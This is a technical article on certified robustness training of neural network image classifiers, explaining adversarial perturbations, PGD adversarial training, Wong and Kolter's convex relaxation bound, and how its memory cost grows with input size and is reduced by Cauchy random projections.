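# Certified robustness training of neural networks and how its memory cost grows with input size

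## Adversarial perturbations, certificates and what fills memory during training

Certified training is a family of methods for training neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that their predictions come with a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the predicted class. These methods are needed because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the network err. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace the discovery to two groups working independently. Battista Biggio's group fooled support vector machines and neural networks by solving an optimisation problem for the harmful change, and Christian Szegedy's group found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry,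 Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. A simple attack that changed each pixel's brightness by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut that accuracy to 6.4%.

Guaranteeing that a network resists adversarial perturbations takes extra computation. Some methods also need far more memory than ordinary training, and the amount depends on the number of input values.

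### Balls, margins and certificates

A classifier takes d input values (for an image, the brightness of every pixel in every colour channel) and returns K scores, called logits, one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. A norm measures the size of a change to the input, and the perturbation radius ε sets the largest size that counts as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an image contains every image in which no value has changed by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 ball allows one value to change a lot if the others barely change.

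The same ε allows much larger perturbations in the ℓ∞ norm than in the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube whose corners lie at Euclidean distance ε√d from the centre. For a 32×32 colour image and ε = 8/255 (eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale), that distance is 1.74, about 55 times ε. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and radius.

Robustness at one input comes down to margins. If y is the correct class and j a rival, then

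margin(j) = score(y) − score(j).

The prediction is correct as long as every margin is positive. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction. For a correctly classified input, it proves that the smallest margin stays above zero everywhere in the ball. Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate establishes stability, not correctness, so a network can have a valid certificate for an image it confidently misclassifies. The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at the stated radius. Early papers report robust error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is ordinary accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

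Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness, because a network may resist every perturbation of an image without anyone being able to prove it. Conversely, a classifier can be easy to certify without being robust. The distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary has a closed formula, so certificates are trivial to compute, but Brau and colleagues note that they cover very little if the classifier's margins are small.

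*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between programs that check neural networks. One of its benchmarks uses networks from current certified training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one of these networks has 83.54% clean accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. A network of the same architecture, trained for a radius of 8/255, has 57.19% clean accuracy and 35.49% certified accuracy.

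### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make a loss, a penalty for wrong or hesitant predictions, small on average over the training data. Mądry and colleagues put robust training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation δ for each training example, and the outer minimization finds the weights that give the lowest loss under those perturbations. The inner problem is hard because the loss is a highly irregular function of the input, with many separate local maxima.

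Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the ball, computes how the loss changes with each input value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that has left the ball back to its edge. During training, the attack took 40 such steps for the digits and seven for CIFAR-10. The network then trains on the perturbed image instead of the original, which is called adversarial training. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst point, but only for smooth functions and exact maximisers. Neither condition holds here, so they relied on the observation that the loss still fell steadily.

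They had some reason to trust PGD. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but granted that isolated, higher maxima might exist. In their own results, measured accuracy fell as the attack became more thorough. On the digits, it was 93.2% against 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, it was 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Each of these numbers is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark with networks whose designers planted counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding.

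Certified training approaches the inner maximum from the other side. It computes guaranteed lower limits on the margins over the whole ball and derives the loss from those. With the usual cross-entropy loss the step is short, because the loss is a function of the margins alone:

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−margin(j))), summed over the rival classes j.

The loss grows as any margin shrinks. Putting a lower limit in place of each margin therefore yields a number at least as large as the true worst-case loss, and this gives a chain of inequalities:

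loss at the point PGD finds ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the guaranteed limits.

Lowering the right-hand number can certify an example, whereas lowering the left-hand number proves nothing about the middle one. Once the right-hand number falls below log 2, about 0.69, every term in the sum is below 1, so every margin is positive and the example has its certificate. The drawback is that a high upper limit may reflect either a real weakness or a loose calculation, and training then uses capacity to make the network easy to analyse. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, observe that the resulting networks generally do far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones. (IBP, interval bound propagation, takes little computation and finds the limits by keeping one interval per unit.) Other methods certify examples without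 propagating limits. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, and Lipschitz networks have layers that cap their sensitivity.

### Why not compute the maximum exactly?

Training on the exact worst case would eliminate slack, but the network's nonlinear part makes that case hard to compute. Most of the networks here use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a ReLU's input keeps the same sign throughout the ball, the unit is linear there and needs no special treatment. If the input can take either sign, the ReLU is called unstable, and an exact method must consider the two cases separately. Fixing the case for every unstable unit leaves a linear program, which computers solve efficiently, but r unstable units allow up to 2ʳ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified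 collision-avoidance networks with only five inputs and 300 ReLUs each.

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a solution is easy to check and that every other problem with this property can be translated into it. Their proof turned 3-SAT formulas, a standard kind of logic puzzle, into ReLU networks that reach a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) identified two faults in the proof. It did not limit how many digits a counterexample might need, and some real-valued inputs produced the target output without matching any true-or-false solution of the puzzle. Sälzer and Lange repaired both faults and showed that the problem stays hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. The NP-complete problem is strictly that of deciding whether a counterexample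 exists. A certificate requires proof that none exists, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes this complementary problem as coNP-complete.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, tested whether the hard cases depend on rare coincidences among the weights by adding random noise to every weight and bias. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact method has an expected running time that is polynomial for every network perturbed this way. The theorem concerns the worst starting network, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

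*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of verification program. An incomplete verifier computes limits once and answers either "proved" or "unknown". When the limits are too loose, a complete verifier splits the problem in two, for instance by fixing one ReLU as positive in one half and negative in the other. It then recomputes the limits for each half and repeats the process until it has a definite answer or runs out of time. This method is called branch and bound. Both kinds of verifier are sound, meaning that they never declare a false property proved.

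In the benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, a leading complete verifier, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks and failed to finish 2,994 of them. The networks came from certified training, which had already made them easier to verify. Checking every image during 100 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would require five million checks, which would take about 58 days at one second each. The results would also soon be out of date, because the weights change after every batch.

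### Layers and stored activations

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes in every value from the layer before. A layer with n units and d inputs multiplies its input by an n×d matrix of weights, adds n constants (biases), and usually applies the ReLU, producing n outputs. With 1,000 units on a 32×32 colour image, the layer has 3.07 million weights but only 1,000 outputs.

A convolutional layer uses small square filters, or kernels, of side k. Each kernel slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position, using the same weights everywhere, and the results form a new grid called a feature map. A layer that reads c channels and produces c′ has k² × c × c′ weights, whatever the size of the image, and up to s² × c′ outputs for an image of side s. On the same colour image, 64 kernels of side 3 have 1,728 weights and produce 65,536 outputs, so the outputs now outnumber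 the weights. The layer is still a matrix multiplication, with a huge matrix that is mostly zeros and repeats a few weights many times, so the theory above applies to it unchanged.

Those outputs take up memory during training because they are needed to compute gradients. Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the layers in order and ends with the loss, and a backward pass, or backpropagation, which works back from the loss to find how each weight should change. The gradient for a layer's weights is the product of the gradient passed back from the layer above and the values that entered the layer during the forward pass, so those values must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches the layer. *Backprop with Approximate Activations for Memory-efficient Network Training* (2019) contrasts this with plain prediction, where a program can discard each layer's values, called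 activations, as soon as the next layers have used them.

*Low-Memory Neural Network Training* (2019) divides the total into memory for the model, for the optimiser (gradients and running averages of them) and for activations. In a rough formula:

peak training memory ≈ weights and optimiser state + B × stored activations per example,

where B is the number of examples in a batch. The weights count once however large the batch is, and the activations count B times. Barley and Fröning (2024), in *Less Memory Means smaller GPUs*, traced every allocation during a training step of an image network and found the expected shape: memory climbs through the forward pass, peaks at its end, and drains away during the backward pass, with another peak when the optimiser updates the weights. Across common vision networks at B = 32, activations took 91.8% of the memory on average.

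In their layer-by-layer figures for ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, the convolutional layers hold 42 MiB of weights and 254 MiB of stored inputs, or activations. The first layer has 0.04 MiB of weights and 18.4 MiB of activations, which are the batch of 32 images at four bytes per value. Near the end of the network, where the feature maps are small and there are many channels, some layers have 9 MiB of weights and only 3 MiB of activations.

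Programmers can reduce the total memory. A ReLU needs only the sign of its output for the backward pass (*MONET*, 2026), and activation checkpointing stores some activations and recomputes the rest when they are needed.

### Image size

Four datasets appear often in work on certified training. The last column gives the memory needed to store one 64-channel feature map at full resolution, for one image at four bytes per value.

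| Dataset | Image | Input values d | Classes K | One 64-channel map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28×28, grey | 784 | 10 | 0.19 MiB |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 0.25 MiB |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 1 MiB |
| ImageNet | 224×224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | 12.25 MiB |

Doubling the side of an image quadruples d, since the number of pixels is the side squared. In a convolutional network with unchanged layers, the side of every feature map also doubles, including the downsampled ones, so the stored activations quadruple too, apart from some rounding at the borders. The kernels stay the same size. For ResNet18 at 448×448 pixels, the convolutional layers would still have 42 MiB of weights but about 1,017 MiB of activations. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the side grows sevenfold, so everything proportional to the pixel count grows 49-fold.

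In a fully connected network, the first weight matrix grows instead, because it has n × d entries, while each hidden layer still outputs n values. With 1,000 units, the matrix goes from 3.07 million weights on CIFAR-10 to 150.5 million on ImageNet, or about 600 MB for each copy that the optimiser keeps. The increase is again a factor of 49, but this memory does not grow with the batch size.

### Memory, time and the cost of certifying

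Peak training memory and training time can change quite independently. Adversarial training with seven PGD steps takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training, because it runs about eight forward and backward passes for each one in ordinary training. Its peak memory is hardly any higher, because each pass frees its activations before the next begins. Checkpointing, by contrast, saves memory but makes training slower.

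Certifying predictions after training requires further computation. A Lipschitz network needs one forward pass per image, randomised smoothing needs a great many passes on noisy copies of the image, and a complete verifier may run until its time limit. Verification also needs memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured 26.8 GB when computing bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs to a network with one very wide hidden layer. When they split the work across two processors, each used half as much.

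Certification time also affects the accuracy researchers can report. In the benchmark of Ladner and colleagues, the 2,994 unfinished checks took the equivalent of 35 days of computing. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network has 66.04% certified accuracy with 6.58% of its checks unfinished, and a wider version has 60.28% with 14.33% unfinished. The true robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.

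## Wong and Kolter's convex outer bound and its quadratic memory cost

Training on guaranteed bounds requires a method that is differentiable and fast enough to run on every batch. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, introduced one for multi-layer ReLU networks, either convolutional or fully connected. As the input varies within an ℓ∞ ball, the network's logits form a set that they named the adversarial polytope. This set is generally non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can leave it, and this makes the smallest margin hard to find. Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a larger convex set defined by linear inequalities. If the correct class has the highest logit everywhere in the larger set, it also does in the true set, so the image is certified.

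### Relaxing one ReLU

If a ReLU's input z stays between a lower limit ℓ = −1 and an upper limit u = 3 throughout the ball, the smallest convex region containing its graph is a triangle. Two sides are the straight pieces of the graph, which meet at z = 0, and the third joins the end points (−1, 0) and (3, 3). The third side has slope u/(u − ℓ) = 3/4 and lies on the line y = 0.75z + 0.75.

The upper side is a single straight line, but the lower boundary has a bend. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, and Wong and Kolter chose the slope of the upper line:

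0.75z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.75, for z between −1 and 3.

The gap between the lines is 0.75 everywhere, or −uℓ/(u − ℓ) in general. It shrinks in proportion to the limits, so limits a tenth as large, −0.1 and 0.3, give a gap of 0.075. A small perturbation radius therefore gives a tight relaxation, and a stable ReLU adds no slack.

Linear relaxation treats each unit separately, so it allows combinations of outputs that no single input could produce. In *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026) start from the same triangle and tighten it with extra constraints on selected pairs of units.

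### A backward pass instead of a linear program

Once the triangle has replaced every unstable ReLU, finding the smallest margin means solving a linear program with about as many variables as the network has units. A standard solver could handle a single program, but training would require solving one for every image and every incorrect class in every batch.

Wong and Kolter used duality to avoid the solver. Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual that maximises another, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a number no higher than the original's minimum. A certificate needs only a lower limit on the margin, so one permitted solution is enough, even if it is not the best. They showed that the permitted solutions take the form of a "dual network" that runs from the logits back to the input and is almost identical to ordinary backpropagation.

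Substitution gives the same result and is easier to follow. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant. Replacing each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line, gives a lower bound on the margin. Both lines have slope 0.75, so either one multiplies the weight by 0.75, and the upper line also adds a constant. The result is a weighted sum of the units' inputs z, each of which is a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before. Repeating the step layer by layer leaves a weighted sum of the network's input values. The worst perturbation moves each input value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the bound by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights (the sum of their absolute values).

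Wong and Kolter track these weights with their signs reversed, in vectors called ν:

1. At the logits, ν is −1 for the correct class, +1 for the rival and 0 for the others.
2. At each layer, the dual network multiplies ν by the transposed weight matrix.
3. At each ReLU, it multiplies the entry by 0 if the unit is always off, by 1 if it is always on, and by u/(u − ℓ) if it is unstable.
4. At the input, the result is ν₁, with one entry for each input value.

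The guaranteed limit is then

margin ≥ −ν₁·x − ε‖ν₁‖₁ − Σ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ + Σ ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0).

The first term comes from the unperturbed image x, and the second is the most that a perturbation can subtract from it. The third collects the biases bᵢ of all layers. The fourth sums over the unstable ReLUs and is never positive, because their lower limits ℓⱼ are negative. It is the amount by which using upper lines lowers the bound. For an ℓ2 ball, the ℓ2 norm of ν₁ replaces its ℓ1 norm.

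A network with one input and one hidden unit shows how tight or loose the bound can be. Let x = 1, ε = 1 and z = 2x − 1, so that z lies between −1 and 3. If the margin is 4 − ReLU(z), its true minimum is 1, which the bound matches. If the margin is ReLU(z) + 0.5, its true minimum is 0.5, but the lower line gives 0.75 × (−1) + 0.5 = −0.25, so the certificate fails. A solver using the whole triangle would find 0.5. Wong and Kolter could have adjusted the lower slope for each unit, as the later method CROWN does, but a fixed slope makes the whole backward pass linear. On their trained MNIST network, the dual bound came very close to the exact solution of the linear program.

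### Limits for the hidden units

The lines in the relaxation depend on the limits ℓ and u of every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter computed these limits with the same bound, treating each hidden unit in turn as if it were the output. The first layer's limits are exact because no ReLU comes before it. A unit there with weights w and bias b lies between w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁ and w·x + b + ε‖w‖₁. These limits determine the first layer's lines, which are then used to bound the second layer, and so on up to the logits.

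A much less demanding option is to compute an interval for every unit, treating all the intervals before each layer as independent. Wong and Kolter tried this on a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 units. The actual range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85. Their convex bound came close to that range, but the interval method gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such intervals were of no particular use, but later work on interval bound propagation showed that they could be useful if networks were trained to suit them.

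### What the bound certified

Wong and Kolter used this bound in the loss to train networks on four small datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), HAR (smartphone sensor readings used to identify a person's activity) and SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers).

| Dataset | ε | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, certified training | PGD error, certified training | Robust error |
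|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

On MNIST, a robust error of 5.82% means that 94.18% of test images are certified as correctly classified. The true error under the worst perturbation lies between 4.11%, the error under PGD attack, and 5.82%, so the bound overestimates it by at most 1.71 percentage points. The same bound certified none of the test images on the ordinarily trained network, which misclassified 81.68% of them under PGD attack. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, later trained the same architecture with the exact bound and reached 4.48% robust error.

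On Fashion-MNIST, by contrast, clean error more than doubled. Part of the cause is the term ε‖ν₁‖₁, which acts as a penalty on the weights. Wong and Kolter found that many of the learned filters were mostly zeros, and some were all zeros. Wong and colleagues concluded that the penalty leaves much of a network's capacity unused. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, counts training directly on relaxation bounds among the earlier approaches. The best-performing methods now combine bounds with adversarial attacks.

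At about the same time, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, developed another trainable certificate for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. They bounded the change in the margin by ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient within the ball. Finding that norm exactly means choosing a sign for every input value and a number between 0 and 1 for every hidden unit to maximize an objective that contains products of the two. They relaxed this problem into a semidefinite program, which replaces the products with the entries of a single matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues.

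With d inputs and n hidden units, the matrix has d + n + 1 rows and columns. For MNIST and 500 hidden units, that is 1,285 of each, or about 1.65 million entries. The program depends on the weights but not on the image, so one solution for each pair of classes covers the whole test set. Training uses a dual form that needs only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of the same size. A network trained in some other way required solving the full program, which took about ten minutes per pair of classes and eight hours in all.

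Their network had 35% robust error on MNIST at ε = 0.1, against 5.82% for Wong and Kolter, but much of that difference comes from the architecture. When Wong and Kolter trained the same small network with their own bound, its robust error was 26%. Raghunathan and colleagues then applied each bound to both networks:

| Network trained with | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|
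| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained with the other, so training fitted each network to its own bound. The network with the better certificate also did worse against PGD, so a lower certified robust error does not necessarily mean that a network resists actual attacks better.

Semidefinite relaxations usually give tighter bounds than linear ones, but Maleki and colleagues note that they scale poorly to large networks. For ℓ2 perturbations, *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines some of their tightness with the speed of bound propagation. It works on networks with up to 65,000 units, a size at which traditional linear and semidefinite programs are computationally infeasible.

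### Where the memory goes

Wong and Kolter's method could handle deeper networks, but its memory use limited their size. Two of the four terms in the bound cause this problem. For the image and bias terms, the program can add up contributions as it goes, so it needs only one vector per layer. It cannot do this for ε‖ν₁‖₁ and Σ ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0). Contributions of 3 and −3 add up to 0, but their absolute values add up to 6, so the program must compute each contribution separately before summing them.

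To bound all the hidden units, the program therefore needs a separate number for the effect of every input value on every unit, and for the effect of every unstable ReLU on every unit in later layers. Wong and Kolter computed these numbers by sending an identity matrix through the dual network. This takes one vector for each input value, with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere, and another for each unstable ReLU, starting at its own layer. A single MNIST image becomes a batch of 784 vectors, plus up to several thousand more for the ReLUs. Since the bound is part of the loss, the results must stay in memory until the backward pass has used them.

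The first convolutional layer of the MNIST network produces 16 feature maps of 14×14, the second produces 32 maps of 7×7, and a fully connected layer adds 100 units, for a total of 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 4,804 hidden units. Ordinary training stores one output for each unit, about 19 KB per image. The bound links hidden units to each other, and N units have at most N² links. For this network, that limit is about 23 million values, which would take 92 MB per image, or 4.6 GB for the batch of 50 that Wong and Kolter used.

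A larger network that Wong and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 has 62,464 hidden units, so its ceiling is 3.9 billion values, or about 16 GB. The table compares both networks with versions that have the same layers but take larger images. All figures are for one image at four bytes per value and ignore any savings from the zeros in convolutional layers.

| Network and image size | Hidden units N | Ordinary activations | Input values × units | Ceiling N² |
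|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 28×28 | 4,804 | 19 KB | 15 MB | 92 MB |
| Same layers, 56×56 | 18,916 | 76 KB | 237 MB | 1.4 GB |
| CIFAR-10 network, 32×32 | 62,464 | 250 KB | 0.8 GB | 16 GB |
| Same layers, 224×224 | 3.0 million | 12 MB | 1.8 TB | 36 TB |

Doubling the side of the image only quadruples the ordinary activations, but the number of links between units grows 16-fold.

N² is an upper limit. The actual memory use depends on how many ReLUs are unstable, because stable ones need no vector of their own, and links run only from earlier layers to later ones. Even if every ReLU in the MNIST network were unstable, there would be only 5.4 million links between hidden units, which take up 22 MB, although a program may hold several copies while it works. But the method needs vectors for the input values even if no ReLU is unstable. Their total size also grows 16-fold when the image's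 side length doubles, so stable ReLUs alone cannot make the method fit in memory for large images.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) explain the bound's computational demands the same way in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. Each layer needs its own set of matrices, one for every layer before it, and hidden layers are usually much wider than the output. They estimate that for L layers of n units, the bound takes roughly Ln times as long as an ordinary forward pass. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network took about five hours to train on one Titan X graphics card, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

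Wong and colleagues measured memory use by adding more and more filters to a single convolutional layer and computing the exact bound for MNIST-sized images one at a time. Memory grew with the square of the number of hidden units, and the Titan X ran out at a little over 50,000 units. Storing N² values at that size takes 10 GB, close to the card's 12 GB, so the N² ceiling is a fair estimate of memory use in this case.

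### Unstable ReLUs during training

Certified training reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, which are those whose input can change sign within the perturbation radius. In Wong and Kolter's finished MNIST network, only a small share of the units in each layer were unstable, and about 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were always off. Having fewer unstable units tightens the bound and reduces the resources needed to compute it. Early in training, or at a larger radius, many more units are unstable.

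In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem with the same small MNIST architecture. They trained the network normally for 100 passes over the data and then with Wong and Kolter's loss for another 100, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50. At several points during training, they tried to compute certificates for 50 test images. The graphics card ran out of memory at every point for ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, and at every point before pass 32 for ε = 0.1.

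Webb and colleagues give this memory use as the reason for starting with a small ε. Wong and Kolter did so because some of their runs failed to converge at 0.1 but succeeded when ε started at 0.05. The two explanations are compatible, since a larger radius makes the relaxation looser and also uses more memory.

Wong and colleagues point out that certifying a finished network should need less memory than training it, because the program no longer has to store anything for gradients. They could therefore compute the exact bound at test time even for networks too large to train with it. But Webb and colleagues ran out of memory on a network with fewer than 5,000 hidden units, even though they were only evaluating certificates. A network trained for one radius can also need too much memory to certify at a larger one.

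Wong and Kolter called the calculation "completely infeasible" for ImageNet because it needs a vector for every input value. They did not regard the obstacle as fundamental, since the resource requirements grow polynomially, unlike those of exact verification. They suggested compressing the image before it enters the network, adding a narrow layer early on, or estimating the ℓ1 norms from random projections. Wong and colleagues adopted the random-projection approach in 2018.

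## Random projections that make the same bound linear in network size

Wong and Kolter's bound uses so much memory because it requires passing a separate vector through the dual network for every input value and every unstable ReLU. In 2018, Wong and colleagues replaced these thousands of vectors with a few dozen random ones. Memory then grows linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically, but the bound used in training becomes an estimate.

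### Estimating an ℓ1 norm from random sums

The bound contains the ℓ1 norm ‖ν₁‖₁, and computing it exactly requires finding each entry of ν₁ separately. A weighted sum of the entries takes far less work because the dual network is linear, so the program can feed in the weights in place of the separate vectors and get the sum in a single pass. If the weights are drawn from a suitable random distribution, the program can estimate the ℓ1 norm from the size of the sum.

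Standard Cauchy random numbers have this property. Their distribution peaks at zero, like the normal distribution, but its tails are so heavy that the average of |z| is infinite. Li, Hastie and Church explain in *Nonlinear Estimators and Tail Bounds for Dimension Reduction in l₁* that if z₁, z₂, … are independent standard Cauchy numbers, the sum v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … has the same distribution as a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by ‖v‖₁. Half of all standard Cauchy numbers lie between −1 and 1, so the median of |z| is 1 and the median absolute value of the sum is ‖v‖₁. Normal random numbers would give the ℓ2 norm instead.

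The program draws r sets of weights, arranges them as the columns of a matrix R, and takes the median of the r results:

‖ν‖₁ ≈ median(|νᵀR|).

Take ν = (3, −3), whose ℓ1 norm is 6, and suppose that five random columns come out as follows:

| Column of R | νᵀR | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, −1.2) | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| (2.5, 0.3) | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| (−0.7, −0.2) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| (−1.1, 14.0) | −45.3 | 45.3 |
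| (0.9, −0.8) | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The median is 5.1, which is 15% too low. The mean is 12.7 because one extreme draw dominates it, and using more columns would not fix this.

The median becomes more accurate with more columns. By Li and colleagues' formula, its typical error with r columns is about π/(2√r) of the true norm when r is large, or 22% for 50 columns and 16% for 100. With few columns, the median is also too high on average, by about an eighth for 11 columns and 2.5% for 51.

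### Sending the random columns through the network

The other term that needs separate vectors is Σ ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0), where ℓⱼ is the lower limit of an unstable ReLU's input. Wong and colleagues turned it into an ℓ1 norm with the identity max(a, 0) = (|a| + a)/2. Since every ℓⱼ is negative,

Σ ℓⱼ max(νⱼ, 0) = ½ (Σ ℓⱼνⱼ − Σ |ℓⱼνⱼ|).

For two units with ν = (2, −1) and lower limits −1 and −3, the left side is −2, and the right side is ½(1 − 5) = −2. The plain sum needs one vector, and the sum of absolute values is an ℓ1 norm that Cauchy columns can estimate. (The theorem in the paper prints different scaling factors, but its proof uses these.)

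The whole calculation moves through the network one layer at a time:

1. The program draws r Cauchy columns with one entry per input value and sends them through the first layer's weights. Each unit receives r numbers, and the median of their absolute values estimates the ℓ1 norm in that unit's limits.
2. The limits show which ReLUs are unstable and fix the slopes of their lines.
3. The program draws r new columns with one entry per unit in this layer. It multiplies the entries of unstable units by their lower limits and sets the others to zero. One further vector holds the lower limits themselves.
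4. It sends these columns, and those from earlier layers, through the slopes and the next layer's weights, and takes medians again.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to the logits, where the medians give the estimated margins.

The input and each ReLU layer contribute their own columns, so units deeper in the network need more estimates. In the small MNIST network, each of the 3,136 units in the first layer needs one estimate, each of the 1,568 in the second needs two, and each of the 100 in the third needs three, or 6,572 in total. At r = 50, that makes 328,600 numbers per image.

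The table compares this storage with what the exact bound needs for the networks and image sizes used earlier. The exact column counts only the vectors for the input values, while the projected column also includes the ReLU terms. Both columns give the storage for one image at four bytes per value.

| Network and image size | Exact bound, input values × units | 50 projections |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, 28×28 | 15 MB | 1.3 MB |
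| Same layers, 56×56 | 237 MB | 5.1 MB |
| Large CIFAR-10 network, 32×32 | 0.8 GB | 24 MB |
| Same layers, 224×224 | 1.8 TB | 1.1 GB |

With random projections, doubling an image's side length roughly quadruples the memory, as in ordinary training, instead of multiplying it by 16. But the total is still many times larger than in ordinary training. At ImageNet size, the ordinary activations take 12 MB per image and the projections take 1.1 GB, so a batch of 50 would need about 56 GB for the projections alone.

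The median also saves memory in the backward pass. The gradient of an exact ℓ1 norm depends on every entry of the vector, but the gradient of each median estimate flows only through the middle one of its r numbers and is zero for the rest. However, different units take their medians from different columns, so the program cannot simply discard most of the columns after the forward pass.

In their appendix, Wong and colleagues timed the estimator on the same single convolutional layer as the exact bound. The exact bound had run out of memory at a little over 50,000 hidden units, while the estimator reached 4.2 million on the same Titan X card. Its time and memory both grew linearly, and the largest layer took 0.96 seconds. For the small MNIST network, 10 projections were enough for a test error comparable to that of exact training. Training this way used less than 700 MB on one GTX 1080 Ti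 and took under a minute per epoch (one pass over the training data).

### An estimate for training, an exact bound for the certificate

The sample median falls below the true norm about half the time. When it does, the program subtracts too little from the margin or gives a hidden unit limits that are too narrow. A positive estimated margin therefore does not certify that the network is robust on an image. This matters less for training, because the estimate only has to move the weights in a useful direction.

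One reviewer of Wong and colleagues' NeurIPS 2018 paper objected to the word "provable", arguing that an estimated lower bound can be wrong with some probability, while verification normally means a deterministic proof. The reviewer suggested a title about "statistical guarantees" and asked for a comparison with another statistical method, based on extreme value theory, which already worked on ImageNet classifiers.

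Certification does not require the estimate, because the program can compute the exact bound for each test image after training. That certificate is as deterministic as Wong and Kolter's original one. The reviewer accepted that test-time certificates need no random estimator but still wanted the paper to stress the probabilistic side. The objection does apply to the training loss and to any "certificate" computed with the median. Wong and colleagues describe their robust errors as upper bounds on the error under any attack, a description that fits exact bounds but not median estimates.

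Random projections make training scale linearly with network size, but exact certification at test time still scales quadratically. For the largest CIFAR-10 network in the paper, which has 107,496 hidden units, storing all the links between input values and hidden units at once would take 1.3 GB per image. The code's documentation, Wong and Kolter's *Provably robust neural networks*, describes a function that uses parallel processing on one image at a time when the exact bound does not fit in memory.

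If even that is impossible, a different estimator gives a certificate that holds with high probability. It replaces the median with the geometric mean of the r absolute values, for which Li and colleagues derived explicit limits on the chance of a large error. Dividing the geometric mean by a number below 1 makes it likely to overestimate the norm, and an overestimate keeps the certificate valid. None of the estimates behind a certificate may be too low, so Wong and colleagues divided the permitted chance of failure among them and used the largest of several independent geometric means for each one.

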